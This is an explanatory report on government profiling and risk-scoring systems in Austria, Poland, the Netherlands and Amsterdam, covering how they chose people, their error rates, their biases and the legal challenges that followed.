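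By the time the agency won in court, it had already deleted the system. The ban had covered storing the data as well as using them, and VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* quotes the agency's head, Johannes Kopf, as saying that it had to delete everything connected with AMAS in the autumn of 2020. The deletion wiped out almost all of an investment of about €2.5 million. Kopf said the agency would not revive the system because too much time had passed and today one would probably use AI instead of the old regression calculations.

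## Poland's job-seeker profiling: cut-offs set to produce fixed shares

Austria never ran its profiling system nationwide, but Poland ran one from May 2014 to June 2019. About 340 job centres had to sort every registered unemployed person into one of three groups, called profiles of assistance. As in the Austrian plan, the middle group got most of the help. Unlike Austria's, the Polish system did not forecast anyone's chances of finding work. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025), in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*, studied internal ministry papers and interviewed people who had built the system. They found that the labour ministry first decided what share of the unemployed each profile should hold and then adjusted the formula until it produced those shares.

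### How the formula worked

The formula used 24 questions. The software took eight answers, such as age, sex and education, from the person's registration record. A caseworker filled in the other sixteen during an interview, choosing from fixed lists. Each answer or combination of answers earned 0 to 8 points, and more points supposedly meant that the person was harder to employ. Some questions counted towards "distance from the labour market", which covered obstacles such as disability or a remote home. The rest counted towards "readiness to enter or return to the labour market", which was mostly about motivation. The software added up the points in each category, multiplied the two sums by coefficients and compared the result with fixed boundaries.

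Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, describe the calculation more simply, as one total with a maximum of 155 points.

| Profile | Points | Help available | Duties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I | Up to 22 | Job placement; other programmes only in "justified" cases | Looking for work |
| II | Over 22 | Every programme in the law, if there was money for it | Looking for work and taking part in programmes, or losing all entitlements |
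| III | Over 59 | No regular programmes, only outsourced services and optional schemes that few offices ran | None |

People in all three profiles had free public health insurance. *Profilowanie pomocy dla osoby bezrobotnej* (Flaszyńska, 2020) lists the help that job centres recorded for each profile. Internship referrals made up 9.9% of the help for profile II and 0.8% for profile III. About 60% of the help for profile III was conversation, advice or information.

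A 52-year-old woman in a remote village who left school early, speaks no foreign language and has been out of work for more than two years would get 32 points for those facts, which would put her in profile II. If she then told the caseworker that she registered mainly for health insurance and wouldn't have done so if she had it from another source, she would get 8 more. She would also get 7 points for thinking that the job centre should find her work, 8 for being unable to say when she could start, 4 for not having prepared a CV in the past month and 1 for being willing to take a minimum-wage job only on certain conditions. If her other answers added no points, her total would be 60 and she would go into profile III. A man with the same history and answers would have 59 points and stay in profile II, because the formula gave every woman one extra point.

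### Planned and actual shares

The ministry tried out its questionnaire in 24 job centres between July and September 2013. It then tested variants of the formula on the results to find one that would put 20% of people in profile I, 60% in profile II and 20% in profile III. An internal report justified this split by "practical, economic and strategic considerations" and the experience of the people involved. In 2015 the ministry changed the target to 15–70–15 and adjusted the formula to match. It estimated that the change would affect the classification of more than 10% of the unemployed, or hundreds of thousands of people. According to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, neither parliament nor the public knew that the ministry was working towards fixed shares. The law defined a profile as the range of help appropriate to the person's needs and mentioned no shares.

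| | Profile I | Profile II | Profile III |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First target | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Later target | 15% | 70% | 15% |
| Share reported in January 2018 | 2% | 65% | 33% |

The reported shares come from HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), and the counts at the end of each year from 2015 to 2019 were similar. Profile II was close to its planned share, but profile III held more than twice its intended share and profile I was almost empty. Poland had about 1.07 million registered unemployed in late 2017, according to a Constitutional Tribunal ruling (Trybunał Konstytucyjny, *Wyrok z dnia 6 czerwca 2018 r. Sygn. akt K 53/16*, 2018). On that basis, roughly 190,000 more people were excluded from the regular programmes than the ministry had planned.

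The shares could drift because the ministry had fixed the boundaries in points, so the formula would have kept producing 15–70–15 only if later registrants had scored like the people in the data used to tune it. Flaszyńska attributes the shift to the economic recovery, since those who could find work left the register and those who remained had more serious difficulties. That can't be the whole explanation, because profile I was already down to about 2% at the end of 2015. Another reason may be that people with few points find work quickly, so they would make up a larger share of those profiled during a year than of those still on the register on 31 December.

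### Why there is no false positive rate

Here, a false positive would be someone in profile I or III who needed the programmes open to profile II. To count such people, researchers need an outcome that shows who needed help. Anybody with the employment records could check the Austrian forecasts by seeing whether a person had found work in time. The Polish designers had no such outcome. They set out to measure a hidden quality, which their documents variously call employment potential or activation potential, much as a school test measures mathematical ability.

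Test designers normally check that scores relate to other variables as their theory predicts. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?*, found that the ministry never did this. It relied instead on Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistent the answers to a set of questions are, and changed the points to raise it. For the readiness scale, alpha rose from 0.395 in the pilot to over 0.7, the usual minimum. For the distance scale, it was still below 0.6 in December 2014. The resulting points had little to do with job prospects. A person who spoke no foreign language got 7 points, while someone who had been out of work for one to two years got 2. Even a questionnaire with a high alpha can put the wrong people in profile III, because alpha measures only consistency.

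The ministry also took the lack of mass objections from job-centre staff as a sign that the tool worked. In the first months, staff changed only 0.58% of profiles, but this measures how often caseworkers overruled the computer, not how often it was wrong.

The statute uses the word "needs", but parliament didn't define it. A researcher could choose an outcome now, such as finding a job within a year without help, and compute an error rate from old records. Choosing two years instead would give a different rate, and neither figure would show how well the formula did its job, because the ministry never specified an outcome. The self-fulfilling effect that critics feared in Austria could also distort the records, because profile III itself kept people out of programmes. Poland's Supreme Audit Office concluded that the lack of support had helped to entrench their unemployment.

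Mistakes were probably common, though nobody can count them. In a 2019 survey of caseworkers at 190 job centres, 66% said that unemployed people had trouble with some of the questions, and 61% said that in at least half of their interviews they had met situations the lists of answers didn't cover. People in the pilot had named homelessness and criminal records as obstacles to finding work, but the list of obstacles included neither. The formula made no allowance for such errors, and one badly recorded answer could move a person near a boundary into another profile.

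### Quotas and costs

Under a quota, a person's profile can change even if their score doesn't. Suppose a district has 1,000 unemployed people, of whom 200 score 48 or more and 150 score 53 or more. Anna scores 50. If profile III has to hold 20% of the register, its boundary is 48, so Anna is in it and can't get a training course. When the ministry cuts the share to 15%, the boundary rises to 53 and Anna moves to profile II. Then a factory closes, and 1,000 skilled workers with low scores join the register. Fifteen per cent of the register is now 300 people, so if the ministry lowers the boundary to keep the share at 15%, Anna goes back into profile III.

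If the agency instead uses the cost rule, and considers refusing a course to someone who needs it three times as bad as giving one to someone who doesn't, it should refuse a course only when the chance that the person doesn't need it is above 75%. If that chance is 60% for Anna, she keeps her access, regardless of how many people this leaves in profile II or who else registers. The agency can still move the cut-off when money is short, but it would have to decide that wasted places now matter more, and people could dispute that decision.

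Outsiders can't work out how the Polish quotas weigh false positives against false negatives, because a score of 59 doesn't correspond to a probability.

The quotas didn't match the number of programme places. In 2011, fewer than 13% of registered unemployed people took part in any programme, while the ministry planned to put 60%, and later 70%, in profile II. If capacity stayed at about that level, there were around five eligible people for every place, so caseworkers still had to choose among them. The formula mainly determined who was ineligible.

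### Who chose the shares, and why

Managers at the ministry and its labour market department made the main decisions, with help from staff of eight job centres. Participants told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur that the questions and the first set of points came out of "brainstorming" and disputes. Only later did the ministry bring in a statistician, to improve the questionnaire's reliability and adjust the formula to produce the shares the ministry had already chosen. The first version with points was ready in January 2013, more than a year before parliament passed the law it was supposed to implement. One member of the team recalled that the outlines of the law were still secret, "so we did some things a bit in the dark".

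Lack of money was an important reason for the quotas. Under the old rules, about 90% of the unemployed belonged to some priority group, such as young people or the long-term unemployed, and there were far too few places for them. Increasing the budget was politically difficult, so the ministry gave priority to fewer people.

The other reason was the belief that many people registered only for the health insurance. Job centres had long complained that these people took up caseworkers' time and had no interest in a job. The ministry had tried to separate insurance from registration, but the finance ministry didn't agree. The ministry's handbook for staff presented profile III as a way to identify people "barely or not at all interested" in help. The belief had some basis. Flaszyńska reports that 41% of people who registered in the first half of 2019 gave insurance as their main reason, though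 the questionnaire allowed only one main reason and a person can want both insurance and a job. Profile III suited people who wanted only the insurance, because it removed the duty to look for work. It also took programmes away from people whose points came from illness, poor schooling or years without work, and who had much more to lose.

The ministry's case for uniform criteria was stronger than its case for the shares. Before 2014, caseworkers had wide discretion over who got a place. Practice differed between districts, and critics accused offices of favouring people who would have found work anyway. The ministry couldn't simply order offices to change, because local governments had run them since 2000. With one questionnaire and one set of points, two people in the same situation should get the same access wherever they live. The ministry reported in 2015 that the formula had considerably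 reduced differences between caseworkers' decisions. Parliament's 2017 submission to the Constitutional Tribunal also described profiling as necessary for effective help.

Caseworkers didn't collect the answers uniformly, though. In the 2019 survey, 82% said they reworded the questions in at least half of their interviews. Uniformity is also a drawback when the criteria are poor, because every office in the country then makes the same mistake.

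### What caseworkers did with the result

Caseworkers had the final say on the profile, but they changed fewer than 4% of the computer's recommendations. In the first six months, more than half of them made no changes. They had to justify a change but could accept the recommendation without explanation. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that most lacked time to consider cases in detail and that they feared trouble with their supervisors if somebody later questioned a decision. In November 2014, the ministry took steps to encourage changes, including providing a list of ready-made reasons.

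The 4% figure understates the staff's influence, because some caseworkers chose answers that would produce the profile they wanted. HIIG describes some offices where the computer effectively decided, some where the profile was one part of a wider assessment, and some where staff adjusted it to what the unemployed person hoped for. In the 2019 survey, 58% of caseworkers said they always or mostly corrected a profile that seemed wrong to them. If so, they either seldom thought a profile was wrong or had often already obtained the one they wanted when filling in the questionnaire. Nobody knows how many profiles they influenced in this way, or whether their changes brought people closer to the help they needed.

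In a 2016 ministry survey of 327 job centres, 54% called profiling too inflexible and said it sometimes prevented them from helping people effectively. Flaszyńska partly blames caseworkers, arguing that they assigned the profiles and could change them at any time, and that many treated the questionnaire as a bureaucratic duty. But she also considers it a serious mistake that the law tied each programme so strictly to a profile.

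### Secrecy, the courts and repeal

The ministry kept the questions, points and boundaries secret, arguing that people would otherwise manipulate their answers. In 2014, an online newspaper published a leaked copy of the questionnaire. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, asked for the formula the following year and sued when the ministry refused. On 5 April 2016, an administrative court in Warsaw ruled that the formula was public information.

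The ministry's fear was partly justified. Flaszyńska describes people who found the questions online and gave answers that would put them in profile III, so that the job centre would leave them alone. Others aimed for profile II to get its programmes. But secrecy also prevented honest people from finding out which answer had kept them off a course, and it hid questionable choices by the designers. One question was what people could do to improve their chances of finding a job. Answers that counted as a good sign included working without a contract, although the Labour Code requires a written one.

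In December 2016, Poland's Ombudsman challenged the profiling rules before the Constitutional Tribunal, arguing that people had no adequate way to appeal against a profile and that the statute let the minister decide what personal data to collect and how to set the profiles. The minister replied that people could ask for a new profile at any time, and that an appeal body would have to judge a conversation that nobody had recorded.

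The judgment, K 53/16, came on 6 June 2018. According to the Constitutional Tribunal's *The management of assistance intended for the unemployed* (2018), the judges unanimously accepted the lack of a separate appeal but struck down the minister's power to set the rules, because the constitution requires rules on collecting personal data to be in a statute. They gave parliament twelve months to act. They didn't rule on the quotas or on whether the profiles matched people's needs. Parliament could therefore have met the objection by moving the list of data into the statute without changing the formula.

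Instead, it abolished profiling, and job centres stopped assigning profiles on 15 June 2019. The Supreme Audit Office had warned that the system could discriminate, because single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to end up in profile III. In the ministry's 2016 survey, 88% of job centres had said that the help allotted to each profile was unsuitable.

The ministry kept the questionnaire as an optional interview aid and did not change how the two scales were calculated. When Flaszyńska asked job centres in January 2020 whether they could still identify people who were far from finding work, all 317 that answered said yes. One of them had introduced its own letter codes, with A for the old profile I, B and C for profile II, and D for profile III.

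## The Dutch childcare benefit scandal: small errors treated as fraud

A wrong profile in Poland could keep someone off a training course, but in the Netherlands a parent whose claim drew the attention of the benefits office could end up owing a year's childcare money or more. Van Nispen (2024), presenting the findings of a parliamentary inquiry into the state's fraud policy, quoted a mother, Dulce Gonçalves Tavares, whom the tax authority had told to repay €125,000. The chain of decisions leading to such debts sometimes began with an algorithm selecting a claim for checking, but in many other cases it began with officials targeting a whole group of parents.

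The childcare allowance, introduced in 2005, refunds part of what working or studying parents pay for registered childcare. The refund ranges from 33.3% of the cost for high-income families to 96% for low-income families, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). Parents pay the rest, called the personal contribution. The state pays the allowance in advance and calculates the final amount afterwards, so a parent who reported the wrong hours or income gets a bill. About 583,000 households received the allowance in 2020, according to the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. The social affairs ministry set the conditions, and the tax authority's benefits office, Belastingdienst/Toeslagen (now Dienst Toeslagen), paid the money, checked the claims and collected the debts.

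### How the risk model chose claims

In April 2013, the benefits office began to score claims for childcare and rent allowance with its risk classification model. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a letter sent to parliament that November, gives the official account. Once a month, before payments went out, the model scored each draft decision from 0 to 1 for the risk that it contained an error. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90% were under 0.2. Staff then checked as many of the highest-scoring new applications and changes as they had time for, so the cut-off varied with the number of staff available that month.

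The indicators included income, debts from earlier allowances, the number of children, the type of childcare, whether the parent had a partner, and the distance between home and the childcare. Staff proposed the indicators, and the software calculated their weights from thousands of past claims that officials had marked as correct or incorrect. The personal contribution, the share of childcare costs that parents paid themselves, was often one of the strongest indicators because officials found more mistakes where it was small. But the state refunds more to poorer families, so a small contribution is often a sign of low income.

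The past claims came first from manual checks, and later also from claims the model had selected. A model trained only on its own selections gets no data on mistakes among the people it rates as low risk. The office reduced this problem by also checking some claims chosen at random, though the ministry did not say how many. Random checks couldn't fix the labels, which recorded what an official had decided under the strict rules of the time. A claim could be labelled incorrect because a document was missing or because the childcare never took place. The model therefore learned to find people who would fail a paperwork check, whether or not they had cheated.

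*Blind voor mens en recht*, the 2024 report of the Tweede Kamer inquiry chaired by Van Nispen, criticised the benefits office for confusing the risk of a mistake with the risk of fraud. The office had built its model to find claims likely to contain mistakes, but in practice it mixed up the two. A parent who forgot a signature was a false positive only if the system was looking for fraud. The office could reasonably ask such a parent for the signature or for any money overpaid, but anything it did to them beyond that was the harm of a false positive.

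| Result of the check (childcare claims, 2014–2019) | Claims | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Allowance stopped | 10,181 | 39% |
| Allowance lowered | 6,155 | 24% |
| Allowance unchanged | 7,866 | 30% |
| Allowance raised | 1,813 | 7% |

These figures come from Belastingdienst/Toeslagen's *Data-analyse uitkomsten handmatige behandeling na selectie door het Risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, which covers 26,054 checks on 20,022 people. Reading them as a precision of 63%, which would be good for a system looking for something rare, may overstate how well the model worked, because in 6,699 of the 10,181 stops the office had sent one letter asking for documents and no reminder. The table doesn't distinguish people who missed that letter from people with no right to the allowance. Only 7,222 of all the checked claims ended at zero, so at least 2,959 of the stopped claims ended with some allowance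 for that year. The office may have reversed some of those decisions, and other stops may have covered only part of the year.

For the 30% whose allowance stayed the same, a flag mostly meant a wait, and accounts of it differ. The ministry wrote that new applicants waited for their first payment, sometimes for several months, which could get them into financial trouble. Parents who already had an allowance kept receiving the old amount while a requested increase was on hold. Amnesty International describes the immediate effect of selection as a suspension of payments, without making that distinction. The officials who did the checks knew neither the score nor the reason for it. This kept the score from influencing their judgement, but it also meant they couldn't go straight to the doubtful item or tell the parent what it was.

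### Citizenship as a warning sign

One indicator raised the score of applicants without Dutch citizenship. People with Dutch and another nationality counted as Dutch. The ministry said it included the indicator because of a fraud by a Bulgarian gang, which came to light around the time staff were building the model, and because in staff's experience applicants without Dutch nationality had trouble with the forms and made more mistakes. The deputy national ombudsman questioned the indicator as early as 2013. After the office explained its rules, the deputy concluded that they weren't discriminatory by design but could be in their effects.

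The citizenship indicator counted for less over the years as the model's data included more correct claims from people without Dutch citizenship. The office removed it from the childcare model in October 2018 and from the rent model after April 2019. The ministry suggested that better help on the website, including in other languages, may have contributed to the decline. If so, the indicator had partly measured how hard the forms were for newcomers, which the office could have addressed from the start by helping them fill in the forms.

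In July 2020, the data protection authority found that using nationality in this way was unlawful and discriminatory, and unnecessary because the office had less intrusive options. It imposed a fine in December 2021. Amnesty International called the practice racial profiling because it treated membership of a group as grounds for suspecting a person. The office argued that the indicator predicted mistakes, but this doesn't answer the objection, because a group can make more mistakes on average while most of its members make none, and those members still got higher scores.

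In late 2019, at the request of an advisory committee, the office examined the 1,000 highest childcare scores from one month of that year, when the childcare model no longer included citizenship. People without Dutch nationality were still over-represented, as were single parents, city dwellers, families with incomes below €20,000 and parents who used many hours of childcare. An analysis in 2022 found that another indicator, based on the citizen service number, also had a discriminatory effect. The ministry attributed part of the pattern to poorer families receiving the largest allowances, but it didn't rule out bias. An annex to the 2022 analysis, *Overzicht van de analyse op de uitkomsten van het risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, shows that 23% of the people selected had a partner, against 86% in the comparison group.

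### All or nothing

A flag did so much damage because, until October 2019, the benefits office could reclaim a whole year's allowance over a missing signature or a slight underpayment of the personal contribution. According to the House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of parliament's first inquiry into the scandal, no law explicitly required this. In 2009, the office asked the State Advocate, the government's lawyer, about parents who had paid no contribution. The State Advocate recommended lowering the allowance and assessing each case separately, but called the strict reading of the law, under which these parents had to repay everything, arguable. The office chose the strict reading and defended it in court, and the Council of State, the highest administrative court, accepted it. The office later applied the same rule to administrative errors.

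At the inquiry's hearings, the law professor Bert Marseille used the example of a €10,000 allowance and a €100 mistake to show that the office could have been milder. Suppose a year of childcare costs €11,000. The state pays €10,000, and the parent should pay €1,000 but pays only €900. The table shows what the parent would owe under four rules.

| Rule | Parent repays |
| --- | --- |
| The office reclaims the whole allowance (the practice until October 2019) | €10,000 |
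| The office cuts the allowance by the unpaid share of the contribution (Marseille's suggestion) | €1,000 |
| The office reclaims only the unpaid contribution (officials proposed this in 2014) | €100 |
| The office bases the allowance on the childcare costs actually paid (the principle adopted in 2019) | €91 |

The parent has made the same mistake in every row and would have the same risk score. Under the first rule, the debt is a hundred times the shortfall, although the state's money paid for childcare that the child received. The rule also cost poor families the most. On the same €11,000 bill, a family with a 96% refund would lose €10,560 over a missing signature, while a family with a 33.3% refund would lose about €3,660. Since poor families also received a disproportionate share of the highest risk scores, officials using the model disproportionately checked the families who would lose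 the most money.

Suppose the office flags 300 parents who have each made this €100 mistake. If it reclaims everything, they owe €3 million in total. If it bases the allowance on the costs they paid, they owe about €27,000. To bring the total down that far with a higher threshold while keeping full recovery, the office could flag only two of the 300. Under the cost rule, if paying out a fraudulent claim costs the state €10,000 and a wrongful flag costs an honest parent €10,000, the office should act only on claims that are more likely than not to be fraudulent. If a wrongful flag costs €91, it can act on claims with just a 1% chance of fraud. The office imposed the harshest consequence on weak evidence, which makes sense only if the parent's loss hardly counts.

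### The label that ruled out a payment plan

A parent who couldn't repay at once could ask for a payment plan with monthly instalments based on what they could afford. After two years they didn't have to make further payments, though the tax authority could deduct any remaining debt from their benefits and tax refunds for another three years. The tax authority refused such a plan if it thought the debt was due to malice or gross negligence. The parent then had to repay everything in 24 equal instalments, which comes to €417 a month on a debt of €10,000 and more than €5,200 a month on a debt of €125,000. Parents who missed payments risked losing their car or their home. A finding of malice or gross negligence could also shut parents out of debt counselling.

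According to official memos from 2019, the authority had refused about two-thirds of requests for a personal plan on these grounds. A common reason was that the parent had been late to report the end of childcare, and in many cases no second official reviewed the refusal. The state secretary for finance estimated that 25,000 to 35,000 people had received the label between 2012 and 2019. A random check found that it was unjustified in 94% of cases by the criteria of 2020, which means its precision was about 6%. Some of the 94% may have cheated, because the check also counted cases in which officials hadn't properly recorded their reasons, as they should have for a label that can cost someone their home.

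Officials may also have used a debt cut-off to assign the label. A memo of February 2016 proposed applying it automatically to every parent who owed more than €3,000, to clear 7,000 requests for payment plans quickly. Amnesty International describes this as the practice, but the House of Representatives couldn't establish what became of the proposal. The Ministerie van Financiën admitted in a second letter of 2021, the *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* of 8 December, that officials had often given the label too readily when a debt exceeded a certain amount. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the size of a debt depended on how much allowance the family had received and was almost no evidence of intent. A debt threshold would therefore have picked out parents with low incomes and several children in childcare.

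### Group investigations

Many families got into this position without the model being involved. In August 2013, the tax authority set up a team, CAF (Combiteam Aanpak Facilitators), to pursue "facilitators", people who organised fraud for others, such as dishonest childminding agencies. When the team suspected an agency, the benefits office could stop the allowance of all its clients from a certain date and ask each of them for many documents. Parents had to prove that they were entitled to the money, and one missing item could force them to repay several years of it.

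The best-known case, CAF 11, concerned a childminding agency called Dadim. On 10 April 2014, the office decided to stop the allowances of about 302 parents. Investigators had visited some childminders by then, but they didn't inspect the agency itself until late May. After that visit, they and the criminal investigators and prosecutors they consulted concluded there was no evidence of fraud at the agency.

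The tax authority's managers had an estimate of how many innocent people the group approach would hit. When they first evaluated the CAF team in February 2014, the managing director, Hans Blokpoel, described the clients it dealt with as 80% "bad" and 20% "good". He later said under oath that the percentages were assumptions without any particular evidence and were meant as a warning. The director general accepted the approach anyway. The managers agreed to tell politicians about the problem, but the item stayed on their action list for a long time and then disappeared, with no record of what happened to it. At the same meeting, they also lowered the threshold for stopping a benefit from "serious doubt" to "reasonable doubt".

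Even if the 80% had been right, stopping an allowance would have been justified only if wrongly stopping one family's payments was less than four times as bad as letting one guilty family keep theirs. In money alone, the two errors might be about equal, at a year's allowance each, and the approach would be justified. But losing €10,000 does far more damage to a low-income family than to the treasury, and the approach fails if that damage is counted. There is no sign that the managers made this comparison. Their figure may also have been far too high. By December 2019, 280 of the 287 CAF 11 parents had received compensation. It was for the way the office had treated them, so it doesn't prove that all their claims were in order, but it is hard to reconcile with four out of five being guilty.

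At first, the ministry told parliament that the group investigations hadn't used the risk model. The accountancy firm PwC later found that risk scores had helped to trigger a handful of them, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2023). In one of these cases, officials investigated 41 people and stopped at least one benefit for 15 of them. PwC found no sign that the office had shared scores with other government bodies.

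The number of victims also suggests that the model played a limited part. It selected 20,022 childcare claimants between 2014 and 2019, and 4,451 of them have since been recognised as victims of the scandal, some provisionally. By June 2021, 19,000 parents had already received compensation, so the model had selected fewer than a quarter of the recognised victims in those years, and a different check may have harmed some of the 4,451.

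Dienst Toeslagen's *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024) tested whether officials were harsher on people the model had selected. Its staff compared 600 of the model's childcare cases with 600 that officials had checked only because the allowance was large, and found no sign of harsher treatment. Two outside professors reviewed the work. Among parents who hadn't fully answered a request for documents, 71 of 221 in the model's group got a reminder, against 14 of 197 in the other. But both groups faced the all-or-nothing rule, so the study can't show that the treatment was fair. The staff also did not judge whether the model had been right to select anyone, and a parent it had not selected would usually not have been checked.

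### Why the state put up with so many false positives

The law was already strict before 2013. When the government designed the benefits system, the Council of State's advisory department recommended a hardship clause that would have let the office depart from the rules in extreme cases. The cabinet refused, effectively arguing that an office handling so many payments had to work like a machine.

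In the spring of 2013, the media reported that a Bulgarian gang had collected rent and healthcare allowances using fake addresses. The fraud did not involve the childcare allowance, but the outcry affected the whole benefits office. Frans Weekers, the state secretary for finance, told its staff that enough was enough and warned parliament that extra checks might delay payments to law-abiding people. Prime minister Mark Rutte chaired a new committee of ministers on fraud. In a letter to parliament that autumn, the committee promised that the state would act proportionately and distinguish deliberate fraud from honest mistakes. By then the benefits office was already pursuing its hard line, and the committee had almost no influence over it.

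The office also had a financial incentive to stop allowances. It received €25 million a year for extra checks, on condition that it recouped the sum every year by awarding fewer benefits incorrectly. Most of the money, €16.5 million, came from the childcare budget of the social affairs ministry, which wanted it back. A wrongful refusal costs nothing to an office that counts only its own cash, and this office could even gain from one, because a wrongly stopped allowance also helped to meet the target unless the parent got it reversed. In late 2018, staff who should have been handling parents' objections carried out checks instead so that the office could meet its target, and the new director had to postpone 1,950 objections by six weeks.

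Gerard Blankestijn, who ran the office until 2018, testified that the savings came from ordinary work, such as refusing applicants who didn't live in the Netherlands. Weekers denied knowing that the office treated the sum as a target. Both accounts may be true, but wrongful refusals count toward a savings target just as legitimate ones do. An advisory committee later called the arrangement an entirely inappropriate incentive.

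The social affairs ministry also used parents' debts to pressure childminding agencies. Its plan of early 2014 aimed to force bad agencies out of business, partly by stopping payments to parents whose records contained errors. Officials knew from the start that about 80% of the agencies had no timesheets, so they could expect to find errors almost everywhere. Under such strict rules, nearly every claim counts as wrong, so a high hit rate doesn't show that the checks are finding fraud. The minister, Lodewijk Asscher, approved the plan and later said that the effect on parents hadn't been clear at the time.

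Several people could have stopped this, but each had a reason to leave it to someone else. In late 2012, Weekers wanted to reclaim only the unpaid contributions in one large case. On 19 December, the Council of State upheld full recovery, and Weekers gave in on the advice of officials. In 2014, the tax authority's own officials proposed the same milder rule, but the social affairs ministry opposed any change. Ministers mostly heard about single cases that officials had presented to them as fraud, and the courts kept ruling that the office didn't have to consider proportionality. Of the 20,022 parents the model had selected, only 1,559 lodged an objection and 200 went on to court, so complaints gave little indication of how many had suffered.

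### Compensation and a different way of choosing claims

On 23 October 2019, the Council of State abandoned its earlier reading of the law, ending the all-or-nothing approach. Two weeks earlier, the two state secretaries responsible had decided to work out a proportionate rule, which took effect that December. A House of Representatives report a year later found breaches of basic principles of the rule of law, and blamed parliament and the administrative courts as well as the tax authority. The cabinet resigned in January 2021.

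By June 2021, 42,000 parents and caregivers had come forward as victims. Of these, 19,000 had received compensation of €30,000 each, or more if their losses were greater, for a total of at least €570 million. Some families also lost custody of their children, and the Commissie Toeslagen en Uithuisplaatsingen's *Erfenis van onrecht* (2025) lists damaged relationships between these children and their parents among the lasting effects.

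The benefits office last used the risk model in November 2019, when it moved the staff who did the checks to a growing backlog of objections and complaints. It formally shut it down in July 2020 because the model didn't comply with data protection law. The 2024 inquiry criticised the technical work, including the lack of statistical correction for bias and the lack of statistically relevant indicators. The finance ministry had told parliament that staff used only indicators that predicted mistakes. Both statements can be true, because an indicator can predict which claims officials will reject without being relevant to fraud.

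As a replacement, the office designed a "treatment choice model" that doesn't learn from past decisions. Staff write down fixed warning signs, such as a rent that changes three times in quick succession, and can check any claim that shows at least one of them. The official knows why the claim was selected, tells the claimant, and may respond by helping with the form. In September 2021, the office decided to try this on 500 rent allowance claims. That November it was evaluating the results and had no self-learning models in use. Staff could still select childcare claims by simpler rules, such as an allowance above a certain amount. The city of Amsterdam later tried to build a learning model that would reduce the number of people wrongly investigated.

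## Amsterdam's Smart Check: an attempt to wrongly investigate fewer people

In 2019, as the childcare scandal was coming to light, Amsterdam's welfare department began designing Smart Check, an algorithm to choose which benefit applications to investigate. The city wanted to investigate fewer applicants, find problems in a larger share of those it did investigate, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. It also wanted the algorithm to do better than the caseworkers who had been making these choices by hand. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), more than half of the caseworkers' investigations of applications found no evidence of wrongdoing. Harry Bodaar, a former fraud investigator who advised the city on welfare policy, said this could mean that the city had "wrongly harassed people".

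False negatives could hurt applicants too. If the city pays someone too much and notices later, it can demand the money back, which pushes some people into debt. In its documents, the city projected that Smart Check would keep up to 125 residents out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

### How the model chose applications

Caseworkers read every application and sent suspicious ones to the investigations department. Smart Check was meant to take over this screening. It used an explainable boosting machine, a model that largely adds up a separate contribution from each characteristic, so staff can see what raised a score. The city trained it on about 3,400 past investigations, each labelled by whether the case had been worth investigating. The city admitted that these labels were open to subjective interpretation.

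The model used 15 characteristics, including earlier benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. Smart Check flagged any application that scored above 0.56.

When Smart Check flagged an application, one enforcement employee first checked whether it needed investigating, according to *Researchworthiness*, the system's entry in the city's public Algorithm Register. If it did, a second employee investigated and a third, from another department, made the decision. The flag itself didn't stop a payment or reject an application. Investigators could ask for bank statements, summon people to city hall and in some cases visit their homes unannounced, while the applicant waited for money. The register entry calls such investigations "annoying", while Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam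 spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes them as stressful and sometimes traumatising.

### Two verdicts from one table

Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, tested the model with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that data protection law barred the city from sharing individual records, so the journalists sent their tests to city officials, who ran them on the real data and returned totals. The table converts the published percentages for the first version of the model into counts per 1,000 applicants.

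| Per 1,000 applicants | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrongly flagged (false positives) | 137 | 177 |
| Rightly flagged | 209 | 354 |
| Missed (false negatives) | 261 | 243 |
| Rightly left alone | 393 | 226 |
| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The number of missed cases can be estimated from the other figures. If the 137 wrongly flagged Dutch applicants were 25.9% of those who did not warrant an investigation, there were about 530 such people. About 470 others did warrant one, and the model flagged only 209 of them, missing about 260.

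The model flagged 44% of non-Dutch applicants whose applications were in order, against 26% of Dutch ones, so it was biased against non-Dutch people as measured by the false positive rate. But flags on Dutch applicants were more often mistakes, so the model was biased against Dutch people as measured by the false discovery rate, the share of flags that were wrong.

Both verdicts assume that the labels were right. Caseworkers may have been quicker to label a non-Dutch person's case as worth investigating. If they had wrongly labelled 34 of the 354 "rightly flagged" non-Dutch cases, about one in ten, the share of wrong flags would have been slightly higher for non-Dutch people than for Dutch people, and the model would have been biased against non-Dutch people by both measures.

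### Why the measures conflict

The same dispute arose earlier over COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that black defendants who didn't reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high-risk. The tool's maker replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the gap ProPublica found follows from that equal reliability, because black defendants in the data reoffended more often (51% against 39%).

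The proof is short. Suppose a share p of a group's applications deserves investigation. The model rightly flags p × recall of the group and wrongly flags (1 − p) × the false positive rate. Precision is the share of flags that were right, so dividing the wrong flags by the right ones must give (1 − precision) / precision. Rearranging gives

false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × recall.

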